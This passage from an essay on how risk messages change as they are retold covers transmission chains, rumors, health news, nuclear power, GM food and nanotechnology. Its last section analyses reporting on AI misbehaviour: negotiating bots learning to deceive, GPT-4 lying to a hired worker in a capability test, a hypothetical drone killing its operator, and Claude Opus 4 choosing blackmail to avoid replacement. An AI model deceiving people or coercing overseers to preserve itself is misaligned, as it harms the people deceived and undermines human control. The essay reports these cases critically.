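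All these studies of cascades follow a product, a link or a post that stays the same. They don't record when a reader describes an article to a colleague, which is the kind of step that laboratory chains reproduce. So although most people who share an article are close to its source, its claims may spread further when people retell them in their own words.

### Rumors that people could check

Soldiers' rumors in the Second World War are the best-known case of messages improving as they were retold. According to Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Theodore Caplow found that many reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard and dropped details that officials denied. Rumors traveled along a few established paths, and people who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in them. But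 numbers became distorted, as they had in Bartlett's chains.

The soldiers had most of what a linear chain leaves out, including a strong interest in the truth. The same may be true of the students at the girls' school where Schachter and Burdick planted a rumor that spread undistorted. It concerned four students whom the principal had removed from class. But interest doesn't always keep a story short or accurate. After the murder of a 15-year-old girl, people kept adding details about the main suspect, including his marriage and his absence from a party. Shibutani concluded that people judge rumors critically when only mildly excited, and much less critically during a catastrophe.

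Being able to reply to the source may also matter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people mostly change their minds sensibly when they talk with friends and colleagues. He thinks they mostly ignore claims they disagree with when they can't exchange arguments with the source or tell where the claim comes from. On this view, a warning from a stranger is more likely to be ignored than to start a panic.

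### When reassurance spreads faster

In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) found that people playing a game with real money spread reassurance more readily than warnings, unlike people in the triclosan and nuclear power experiments. The researchers put 2,480 people into 108 networks, where each player could communicate with four neighbors. Players started with $2 and could pay $1 to evacuate before a possible disaster, which would wipe out the money of anyone who stayed. They also earned 10 cents for every other player who made the right choice, unless they stayed and the disaster struck.

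One player in each group knew in advance whether the disaster would happen, so informed players made up one in ten of the smallest groups and one in 60 of the largest. The others had to rely on "safe" and "danger" signals from their neighbors. In 20-person groups that were about to face a disaster, about 40 percent of players were signaling "safe" within ten seconds. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and true signals did not spread at a detectably different speed from false ones.

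This happened even though a warning influenced its recipient more than a reassurance did. Players who had heard nothing were more likely to send a safe signal than a danger signal, and some people in extra classroom sessions said they took no news as good news. Each safe signal made its recipients less likely to warn others or evacuate. Some neighbors of the informed player took repeated warnings as a sign of doubt and didn't pass them on.

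Among people who played alone and had no information, 43 percent evacuated. No type of network did better than this when a disaster was coming, and most did worse. But communication also reduced needless evacuations, so it generally made people less likely to evacuate whether or not a disaster was coming.

The two-button game shows the importance of something missing from the chains, which is what people give up by acting on a warning. Players who believed a warning had to give up half their money, whereas tellers in the triclosan chains could repeat every suspected danger without having to stop using their toothpaste. However, a game with only two buttons can't show how a detailed message changes.

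Experience can correct the bias toward reassurance. In Shirado (2022), *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played a similar game four times. When a disaster was coming, only about 20 percent of players evacuated in the first round. Some groups faced a disaster in the first or second round and another in the last, so players could learn from the earlier one. By the fourth round, the evacuation rate had risen by 47 percentage points in networks where players could choose whom to follow, 33 points in networks with fixed connections, and 22 points among people who played alone. The difference between fixed networks and playing alone was not statistically significant.

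Feedback and reputation apparently helped most together. By the last round, true signals also spread further than false ones. People who warn about a catastrophe that has never happened have not had repeated rounds in which to show that they are reliable.

### From journal article to newspaper

Health news provides a short natural chain, in which a university press officer retells a journal article and a journalist retells the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original articles and 668 news stories. About a third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the articles. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not.

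If exaggerated and accurate press releases led to equal numbers of stories, about 39 percent of the stories exaggerated the causal claim, and more than two thirds of those followed a press release that already did. Much of the distortion therefore entered at the first step, the press release. The study was observational, so press officers and journalists may have exaggerated some of the same findings independently. In a later randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues tried to make press releases more cautious. Headlines tended to follow the more careful wording, and the researchers found no evidence that caution reduced coverage.

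The journalists could in principle have consulted the journal articles, but many of their stories repeated the press officers' exaggerations. Being able to check the original therefore doesn't guarantee that people who retell a message will correct its errors.

### What the simple chain is good for

Derex and colleagues accept that linear chains are unrealistic, but argue that experiments, like theoretical models, are often useful because they are simple. If people could hear from several sources, look up the original and drop out whenever they liked, a researcher would struggle to explain why a warning had survived. A chain in which only one thing varies can show whether that thing makes a difference.

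This argument justifies using chains to test causes, but not to estimate how much distortion the public hears. Researchers can restore the missing features one at a time. They have done this by giving people two demonstrators and by separately studying attention, memory and the choice to share. Similarly, Jagiello and Hills showed some tellers the original articles again.

### Arguments that readers can look up

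Many AI risk arguments are written down, and anyone who hears a poor summary of Carlsmith's report can read the report itself. Errors should therefore build up less than they did in Bartlett's chains, and the tenth message in a triclosan chain is probably unrepresentative of what most readers of these arguments encounter.

Changes that need only one retelling should carry over much better. A single summary can replace a probability with a vague word, leave out how confident the author was or misstate a conclusion, and a journalist or popular podcaster can pass the result to thousands of people. Exact copying doesn't prevent this kind of loss, because a quoted sentence can spread without the premises that accompanied it in the report.

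The tendency toward negative messages is a less certain guide to how messages spread outside the laboratory. It appeared in both retelling and sharing, but false reassurance prevailed when heeding a warning cost money. Whether an AI warning grows or fades may therefore depend partly on what people would have to give up to heed it.

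## Did public concern about nuclear power, genetically modified food and nanotechnology follow the same pattern?

Public concern followed a different pattern for each technology. Accidents turned many people against nuclear power. A dispute over unpublished research set off a backlash in Britain against genetically modified (GM) food, while nanotechnology never provoked the backlash many experts expected. The wording of messages can't explain these differences by itself, because regulators, companies and campaigners, who are absent from transmission-chain experiments, also affected how dangerous each technology seemed.

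### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for studying these influences together. They wanted to know why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while others that experts consider serious attract little attention. According to *After amplification*, the question arose from a dispute over a planned nuclear waste facility at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped fund the work. The state opposed the facility, so it had an interest in evidence that fear of nuclear waste could cause economic damage.

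The process starts with an event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution. Most people learn about it through signals, which include news stories, official statements and rumors. Any person or organization that receives signals and passes them on is a "station", which can strengthen some signals, weaken others or add its own. Even the scientists who assess a risk do this. In 1984, when Americans were worried about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) focused on those two sources of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide. It knew that emissions from leaded gasoline were another significant source, but the public heard only about food and water.

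Kasperson and his co-authors expected the public response to depend on four features of the information: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. The response also depends on people's values, the groups they belong to, and what the event seems to reveal about the future, known in the framework as its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more if people conclude that nobody really controls the technology.

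These responses have further effects, or ripples, such as lost sales, new regulations and stigma (a negative image that leads people to avoid a place or product). Ripples can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland ordered 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese destroyed because of bacteria, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25 percent.

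In a chain experiment, a hazard can seem more dangerous only if somebody changes the message. Under the framework, people might also become more worried about an accident because the government closed a factory or two experts argued about it on television, even if every newspaper reported the accident accurately.

Different stations can also have different effects. Zhao and Wu (2021), in *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, surveyed 1,946 people in China in February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People who got more of their information from the news saw the disease as a greater threat, and so did people who got more from family and friends, to about the same degree. But those who got more from the news felt more able to protect themselves, while those who got more from family and friends felt less able. People who felt more able to protect themselves did much more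 handwashing, mask-wearing and distancing, while those who saw a greater threat did slightly less. The survey can't show that the source of information caused these differences, since people who felt helpless may have turned to their families more often.

*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), which restates the original ideas, cites chain experiments as relevant research. It describes the triclosan chains as explaining how social media distorts risks, although those participants talked face to face. It also calls triclosan a "hypothetical risk" when describing the later stress experiment.

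### Nuclear power

*Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World* describes nuclear power's early image as one of growth and prosperity, which suffered as environmental and health risks emerged. The best-known American accident happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Kasperson and his co-authors thought that the radioactivity released would probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

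In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent after Three Mile Island, and to 34 percent after Chernobyl in 1986. It had recovered to 57 percent by 2008, then dropped to 43 percent after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as they were retold in laboratory chains, but support in these polls fell after accidents and partly recovered in the years between them.

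The American nuclear industry began to decline well before the accident at Three Mile Island, although the accident made a recovery harder. Orders for new reactors peaked in 1973 and had collapsed by 1975, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

The reaction may also have created some danger. Kasperson and his co-authors report that operators worldwide began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, and that shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation. They don't estimate whether the checks prevented more harm than the shutdowns and restarts caused.

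A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, provides better measurements of stigma. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine that contained radioactive cesium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 report records four deaths, and contamination in 249 of the roughly 112,000 people whom the authorities checked. Kasperson, Jhaveri and Kasperson (2001), in *Stigma and the Social Amplification of Risk*, report that the wholesale value of the surrounding state's farm produce fell by half within two weeks, although nobody ever found contamination in it. Prices had still not fully recovered eight months later. Buyers may have avoided the produce in the first days out of caution, because they couldn't yet know it was clean, but caution is a much weaker explanation after eight months.

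### Genetically modified food

British newspapers had covered biotechnology fairly favorably for two decades, and supermarkets sold GM tomato paste without much trouble. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, traces the later shift against GM food to two events in 1996. In March, the government announced that people had probably caught a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Later that year, North American soya and maize began to arrive in Europe with GM and conventional crops mixed together.

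In August 1998, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for announcing the results before other scientists had reviewed them. On February 12, 1999, the *Guardian* published a letter from scientists who supported him, and GM food was the lead story in the British media for the next eight to ten days.

Newspapers reported the same event very differently. When Prime Minister Tony Blair said that he ate GM food and considered it safe, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that he had given it his blessing. The *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster" and the food "Frankenstein Food" in its headline. Durant and Lindsey found that the main division was between newspapers that were campaigning against GM food and those that weren't. The campaigners included serious papers such as the *Guardian* and the *Independent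 on Sunday*, as well as tabloids. An editor who wants a ban has a reason to sound alarming, which people retelling a message in an experiment usually don't have.

Political reporters wrote 32 percent of the news articles for which Durant and Lindsey could identify the type of journalist, and science and technology reporters only 10 percent. This suggests that the debate was as much about ministers and corporations as about the food itself. In January, before the media storm, up to a quarter of the articles on GM food also mentioned BSE, compared with 13 percent over the whole period. Durant and Lindsey say this "strongly confirms" that the BSE crisis helped to set off the debate. The figure is suggestive, but most of the January articles didn't mention BSE, and a journalist can compare two scares without one having caused the other.

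Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, measured people's attitudes before, during and after the increase in reporting. This is rare, because researchers can seldom predict a scare. The perceived risk of GM food rose and then fell with the amount of coverage, but its perceived benefits fell and stayed down. Frewer and her co-authors call that drop apparently permanent, although *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* says only that it lasted at least a year.

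Trust in the regulators did not change. It may already have been low, since a MORI poll in early February had found that most people didn't trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety.

Institutions were slower than the public to recover from the controversy over GM food. Most of the food industry stopped using GM ingredients, the government tightened its rules, and commercial planting became less likely. These changes could keep GM food out of the shops even after people had become less afraid of it. If shoppers also saw little benefit in it, supermarkets had little reason to bring it back.

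In the United States, GM varieties made up more than half of the soybean crop by 2000, according to the Department of Agriculture, and people ate it without a comparable revolt. Americans had not recently lived through the BSE crisis. But labels also didn't have to mention GM ingredients, and Rutgers University surveys in the early 2000s found that many Americans didn't know their supermarkets sold such food, so the lack of a revolt is weak evidence that they had considered the risk and accepted it. The two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most, but it does show that the same product can have very different reputations.

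British reporting of risks later changed too. Rooke (2020), in *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, collected 63,423 newspaper articles about health, scientific and environmental risks from 1985 to 2017. The annual number rose from 803 in 1995 to 3,187 in 2000. In those years, stories often set a confident government assurance against an equally confident warning from a pressure group. Between 2005 and 2014, newspapers still published about 2,850 such articles a year on average, but journalists relied more on academics, who spoke more tentatively.

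### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at a scale of billionths of a meter. In the early 2000s it seemed a likely subject for the next scare because it was unfamiliar and invisible, and some of the same kinds of companies and government departments that had promoted GM food were promoting it.

Satterfield and colleagues (2009), in *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*, pooled the available surveys and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one. People who knew little about nanotechnology weren't especially afraid of it, although earlier research on other technologies had suggested they would be. However, about 44 percent were unsure, so opinion could still have changed a great deal.

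A scare about nanotechnology could have started in 2006, when around a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems and other symptoms after using a household spray called Magic Nano. Investigators later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The case got some press attention, but far less than Pusztai's potatoes got in Britain.

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested how opinions might change if people learned more. They gave some Americans a short, balanced description of the technology's possible benefits and risks, and gave others no information. Among those who read nothing, people with opposing cultural values had similar opinions. The description made nanotechnology seem safer to people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom, and more dangerous to people who favored equality and collective responsibility.

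This experiment may help explain why the backlash against nanotechnology didn't come. If information divides people, a technology that few people read about should divide them less. Perhaps also nobody campaigned against nanotechnology as effectively as others had against GM food, or shoppers saw more use in a better sunscreen than in a soybean that was easier to grow. One technology isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

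### Risks that people played down

In 1988, Kasperson and his co-authors listed some risks that attracted too little concern, including smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Studies of famous scares leave out such cases, so they give the impression that the public usually overreacts. The EPA estimates that radon causes about 21,000 deaths from lung cancer a year in the United States, but it has never caused nearly as much alarm as the Three Mile Island accident. No company can be blamed for radon, and its deaths don't come from a single event that would make the news.

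With smoking, some of the organizations that passed on information about the risk deliberately played it down. After research in the early 1950s linked cigarettes to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising more research. In 1965, a year after the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, about 42 percent of American adults still smoked. Some of them were addicted, so this figure doesn't directly measure how dangerous they thought smoking was.

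The tobacco case is a problem for the framework because Kasperson and his co-authors expected disputes among experts to make people more worried, at least about risks they already feared, but the tobacco companies used an apparent dispute to reassure people. People can take disagreement to mean that nobody understands a danger or that there may be no danger, and their conclusion probably depends on whether they want to give up the product.

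The 2022 restatement adds the example of opioid painkillers. Before 2011, the public response was muted even as the warning signs increased, which allowed the problem to grow into a national emergency. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge that most research has been about amplification. *Media amplification under the floodlight*, a study of 20 years of American risk news, notes that most earlier work examined particular events in one place and time. Researchers who choose cases because they caused an uproar will seldom study a danger that everyone ignored.

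### Does the framework explain anything?

Critics object that the framework describes a scare only after it has happened. Its authors largely agree. In 2022 they called it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and defended it as a way to organize evidence and find hypotheses to test. An earlier report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), found that the framework was useful for raising questions but could not fully explain how varied media affect people.

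This defense is reasonable, but it leaves the framework hard to refute. Its supporters can say that a dispute among experts amplified the risk if the public becomes alarmed, or that some other station attenuated it if the public stays calm. A proper test would score the coverage of several new hazards in advance and predict which would cause concern. The study by Frewer and colleagues comes closer than most because it began before the scare, but almost anyone would have predicted that frightening news makes people more afraid. The lasting fall in perceived benefits was harder to predict, and according to the 2022 restatement, research using the framework had tended to focus on harms and neglect benefits.

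Another objection is that it is unclear what is being amplified. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the coverage is out of proportion to the risk or the risk itself has grown. Calling a reaction disproportionate seems to require a true level of risk to compare it with. The 1988 paper denies that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, yet it repeatedly compares public reactions with expert assessments.

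Some later researchers, including Busby and Duckett, avoid this problem by studying how each group responds to the others' views, without treating any group as correct. But this makes it hard to say that people in the 1950s underestimated the danger of smoking, which they surely did. It seems better to use expert estimates as a baseline that may turn out to be wrong. Chain experiments don't need an estimate of the danger, because they compare each retelling with the seed message, but for the same reason they can't show whether the seed was too alarming.

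The framework can also lead officials to treat public concern as a mistake. Kasperson and his co-authors reject this "knowledge deficit model", which assumes that people would agree with the experts if they knew the facts. A technical assessment usually multiplies the probability of harm by its size, but people may also reasonably care whether they chose the risk, who bears it and whether its managers seem competent. The 1988 paper describes amplification as a possible correction to overly narrow assessments.

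Concern about BSE proved justified. Some British newspapers had maintained that the disease could pass to people while the government denied it. According to Rooke, the government's eventual admission vindicated the newspapers and made journalists more skeptical of later assurances. Distrust can also spread from one technology to another. In British workshops described in the 2022 restatement, people discussing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air recalled what they had heard about fracking, a method of extracting gas: "but they told us it was safe".

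### Tests on AI

For most of its history, AI had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with threats to human existence, an idea that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. The study attributes this to public statements by experts rather than to actual disasters. The framework can accommodate such a case because an event can have high signal value without anyone being hurt. The 1988 paper's examples include officials resigning as a matter of conscience, which suggests to people that managers are hiding something.

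The tone of AI news may matter less than its critics think. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a large study of world news found that most headlines about AI were neutral, though more were negative than positive.

The 1988 paper also assumed that repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from those harms. However, the experiments measured individuals' concern. One risk could still displace another on a newspaper's front page or in a government's timetable, where room is limited.

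The most direct recent test is Liu and Zhang's *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (2026). They recruited 491 people in December 2025, most of them through a Chinese research platform, to read about an AI system that answers health questions. One text emphasized the system's convenience, while the other emphasized wrong answers, missed warning signs and the danger of relying on it too much. Participants also read that the system was either a general chatbot or one built for medicine, and that an earlier user had found it better or worse than expected.

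People who read about the dangers rated the system as riskier. The choice of text had a partial eta squared of 0.195, which means that it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other experimental factors left unexplained. The regression results imply an average difference of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, though it varied with the other information:

| Type of system | Earlier user's verdict | Extra perceived risk after the text about dangers |
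|---|---|---|
| General | Worse than expected | 1.12 |
| Medical | Worse than expected | 0.74 |
| General | Better than expected | 0.54 |
| Medical | Better than expected | 0.78 |

There was no neutral text, so the warning may have increased concern, the praise may have reduced it, or both. The questions about risk also overlapped heavily with the warning, including on potential harm and mistaken decisions, and people answered them immediately after reading. The experiment is good evidence that emphasis affects a reader's first impression, but it didn't test whether the concern lasts, spreads to other people or leads to new regulation.

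On average, the warning did not make people less favorable toward using the system or less willing to use it. The most favorable attitudes came from people who had read the warning and then learned that the system was built for medicine and had exceeded an earlier user's expectations. The warning may have given them a reason to value evidence of competence, but this combined effect was small and only borderline significant in some analyses.

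Familiarity may be another reason greater concern didn't put people off. Of the 491 participants, 455 had already used AI for health information, so they could weigh the warning against their own experience, which nobody can do with a warning about human extinction.

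## Which stories do retellings of AI news turn into?

Most people haven't seen the laboratory tests behind the best-known news stories about AI, so they depend on retellings. Many of these resemble one of two stories already familiar from films and novels. In the malevolent-machine story, a machine turns on the people who built or use it, and in the awakening-machine story, a machine becomes conscious. If retelling kept turning quite different reports into one of these two stories, the stories would be attractors.

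The table compares five well-known cases. The last column gives what was true and troubling to begin with, because a frightening version may still be accurate.

| Case | What retellings often dropped | What some versions added | What was true and troubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's negotiating chatbots (2017) | The researchers' ordinary reason for changing the program | Panic among the researchers | The bots learned to mislead, although nobody had programmed them to |
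| Google's LaMDA (2022) | The editing, the leading questions and the changing personas | A chatbot that hired its own lawyer | The chatbot convinced an engineer that it was a person |
| GPT-4 and the hired worker (2023) | The assigned task, the human help and the failure at the end | A wish to protect itself | The model lied to a stranger without any instruction to lie |
| The US Air Force drone (2023) | The officer's later correction | A simulation that never took place (the officer's own mistake) | A badly chosen reward could give a weapon a reason to attack its operator |
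| Anthropic's blackmail test (2025) | The fictional setting and the limited choices | Real engineers trying to switch the model off | The model usually chose blackmail over replacement |

### Facebook's chatbots

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, described chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items and couldn't see the other's. The researchers trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then rewarded it for good deals in practice against a second bot. They kept the second bot fixed because changing both had "led to divergence from human language". That remark is part of one sentence in a technical section, but in a blog post about the work, Facebook wrote more vividly that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", the phrase that later alarmed people.

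The first retellings expressed more curiosity than fear. Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance of the *Atlantic* had written about this "buried line" as a glimpse of the future of language, and Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) passed her article on to readers who might see possibilities for poetry. On July 14, the website Co.Design printed some of the bots' garbled sentences under a headline about whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. According to the article, the bots simply had no incentive to stick to English. One of the researchers compared the result to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item.

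The alarming version appeared about two weeks later. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces one line of retellings from a July 29 story on the website Inquisitr to Tech Times, then to the Indian news agency IANS, and then to Indian newspapers. By then Elon Musk had warned American governors that AI threatened civilization, and had quarreled publicly with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. IANS reported that the bots had begun using their own language days after the quarrel, but Facebook had published the research more than a month before it. Other outlets mentioned Frankenstein and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The Hindu printed the IANS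 story, and the newspaper's readers' editor later used it as an example of a dystopian story that wasn't based on facts.

Mike Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project was still running. He also said the researchers had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English, because they wanted bots that could talk to people. So the claim that Facebook shut the bots down had some basis. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told the fact-checking site BOOM that reprogramming them probably did mean shutting them down for a moment. But people who retold the story added a false motive, that the researchers had acted out of fear, just as Bartlett's tellers added explanatory links to stories.

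Some outlets printed the exaggeration and the correction together. The *Independent* ran a headline about Facebook shutting down robots after they started talking in their own language, but noted in parentheses in the article that the researchers had not been afraid, which readers who saw only the headline would have missed. According to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), the *Mirror*, the *Sun*, the *Independent* and the *Telegraph* ran similar stories on the same day, all based on a single Facebook blog post. A reader who saw all four could easily have mistaken them for separate pieces of evidence.

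The bots' deception was more troubling than their garbled sentences. They sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something better. Lewis and his co-authors wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The researchers also tested the bots with people who had been told they were dealing with other people, and few seemed to realize that their partner was a machine. None of the headlines that Newslaundry and The Register quote mentions deception, so a reader could come away worried about the garbled sentences instead.

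### LaMDA

The story of a machine waking up was part of the LaMDA case from the beginning. LaMDA was a Google system for generating chatbots. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, and a collaborator wrote *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) for colleagues at the company. They presented an interview with LaMDA, and began by conceding that they couldn't definitively answer the question in the title.

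Lemoine and his collaborator asked LaMDA leading questions. Early in the interview, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. Later, the collaborator compared it to Johnny 5, a film robot that becomes conscious after lightning strikes it. A system that has learned to give plausible replies would tend to go along with such prompts whether or not it felt anything, so LaMDA's answers are poor evidence about whether it was sentient.

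According to a note near the end, the "interview" combines nine conversations from two days. The editors changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some questions, but kept LaMDA's answers word for word, apart from joining some together. They also wrote that LaMDA produced different personas, whose properties could vary between conversations, and that the edited version left this out. The omission is serious because one smooth interview makes LaMDA seem like a single speaker with settled wishes. In June 2022, when the case became public, Lemoine wrote that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted.

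Journalists reported his claim alongside reasons to doubt it. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) included Google's reply that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of no one else who had drawn such conclusions. Fortune (2022) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying there was "lots of evidence against" the system's sentience. Futurism pointed out how much the transcript had been edited. Most of these reports told the story of a man who believed a machine had become sentient, rather than the story of a machine becoming sentient.

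One correction even made the chatbot LaMDA seem more independent. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lodewick (2022) reported that Lemoine denied hiring a lawyer for LaMDA. Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, that he had introduced them, and that LaMDA had then hired the lawyer itself.

The LaMDA case is weak evidence that retellings drift toward the story of a machine awakening, because the original message was already that story and many retellings were more skeptical than it was. The case is troubling because fluent text persuaded an engineer who worked on responsible AI that a program was a person, and it might persuade many less knowledgeable users too.

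### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The next case began with a five-point summary in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in March 2023. The report describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of whether early versions of GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy themselves. In the summarized example, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker supplied the answer to the CAPTCHA.

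OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The company warned that it had picked the report's examples to illustrate particular dangers. The case was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the model would lie.

Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives details that the five points omitted. The researchers chose the task of hiring someone and gave the model an account and money. Since the model had no web browser, one of them carried out its commands and described each page to it. The worker finished the original job, setting up an account on another website, without asking any awkward questions. The model then decided to check the new account and ran into another CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the puzzle to a copy of itself, but a researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker could solve it.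 After the hint, the model came up with the lie unaided. Its last CAPTCHA expired before it could submit the answer, so it never got into the account.

As with British health news, then, some of the loss happened before any journalist was involved. A reader of OpenAI's summary couldn't have known who had thought of hiring a worker, or that the attempt failed. Later versions differed from the full account in several ways:

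| Version | How it differed from the full account |
|---|---|
| The Spectator Australia | The chatbot lied partly to protect itself |
| Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* | The model "was able to hire a human", with no mention of help in the passage |
| Futurism | OpenAI's documentation said that the model had received a prompt to hide that it was a robot |
| *Modern-day Ghost Stories* | The researchers directed the model to log in to the new account |

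The first two versions make the model seem more independent than it was, and the last two make it seem less independent. Futurism turned the model's own reasoning into an instruction, which would mean that the model lied only because it was told to. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that quotes Rivlin's passage to criticize it, evidently overcorrects the exaggeration by crediting the researchers with a step that the model took by itself.

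Writers outside journalism changed the story too. The blog Skeptophilia (2023) kept the detail that the AI had been instructed to hire a worker, but described it as "figuring out on the fly" that honesty would not get it what it wanted. That goes only slightly beyond the model's recorded reasoning. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), an academic paper, went much further, presenting the case as a demonstration of the agency that an artificial general intelligence should have. OpenAI had used the example in a passage reporting that the model failed at the larger task.

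The statements "GPT-4 lied to a person, although nobody told it to" and "GPT-4 decided to hire a person to get past a security check" are both frightening. The first is accurate, but the second is mostly wrong because the researchers had made that decision.

### The drone and the blackmail test

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator vetoed some strikes, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers penalized this, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's commands. The Royal Aeronautical Society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world repeated the story.

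The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Many of the news stories were faithful to the published summary and even kept the word "simulated". A researcher who compared them with the summary would have found little distortion, because the mistake was already in that seed message.

The thought experiment still makes the reasonable point that if a system gains only by destroying targets, anyone who can stop it is an obstacle. Hamilton's audience took this argument for a real event, and the story spread much further than such arguments usually do. In Bartlett's experiments, passages of argument shrank to bald opinions when retold, while stories kept a plot. An argument about AI may also have to become a story to spread widely, at the risk that people will later dismiss the argument because the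 story was false.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a blackmail test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic said it designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to decision-makers.

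According to a TechCrunch headline, the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. The article described the fictional company, but the headline alone suggests that the model threatened real engineers. The figure of 84 percent is also easy to misread because, like a quoted p(doom), it can be repeated exactly without its conditions. It then sounds like a measure of how the model usually behaves.

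However, the full description is also disturbing. The developer of a commercial model found that the model usually chose blackmail when its only options were blackmail and being replaced. The retelling "in a test, Claude usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced" leaves out a lot but is still true.

### Why might people prefer these versions?

People readily see intentions where there may be none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched moving triangles and circles described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that evolution favored such mistakes because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. This could explain why The Spectator Australia's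 version described GPT-4 as wanting to protect itself.

Language can encourage the same habit. Freire and his co-authors suggest that active verbs make readers think of their subject as someone acting on purpose. It is hard to write a short sentence about the TaskRabbit test without making GPT-4 the subject of "hired" or "lied" and leaving out the researcher who typed its commands.

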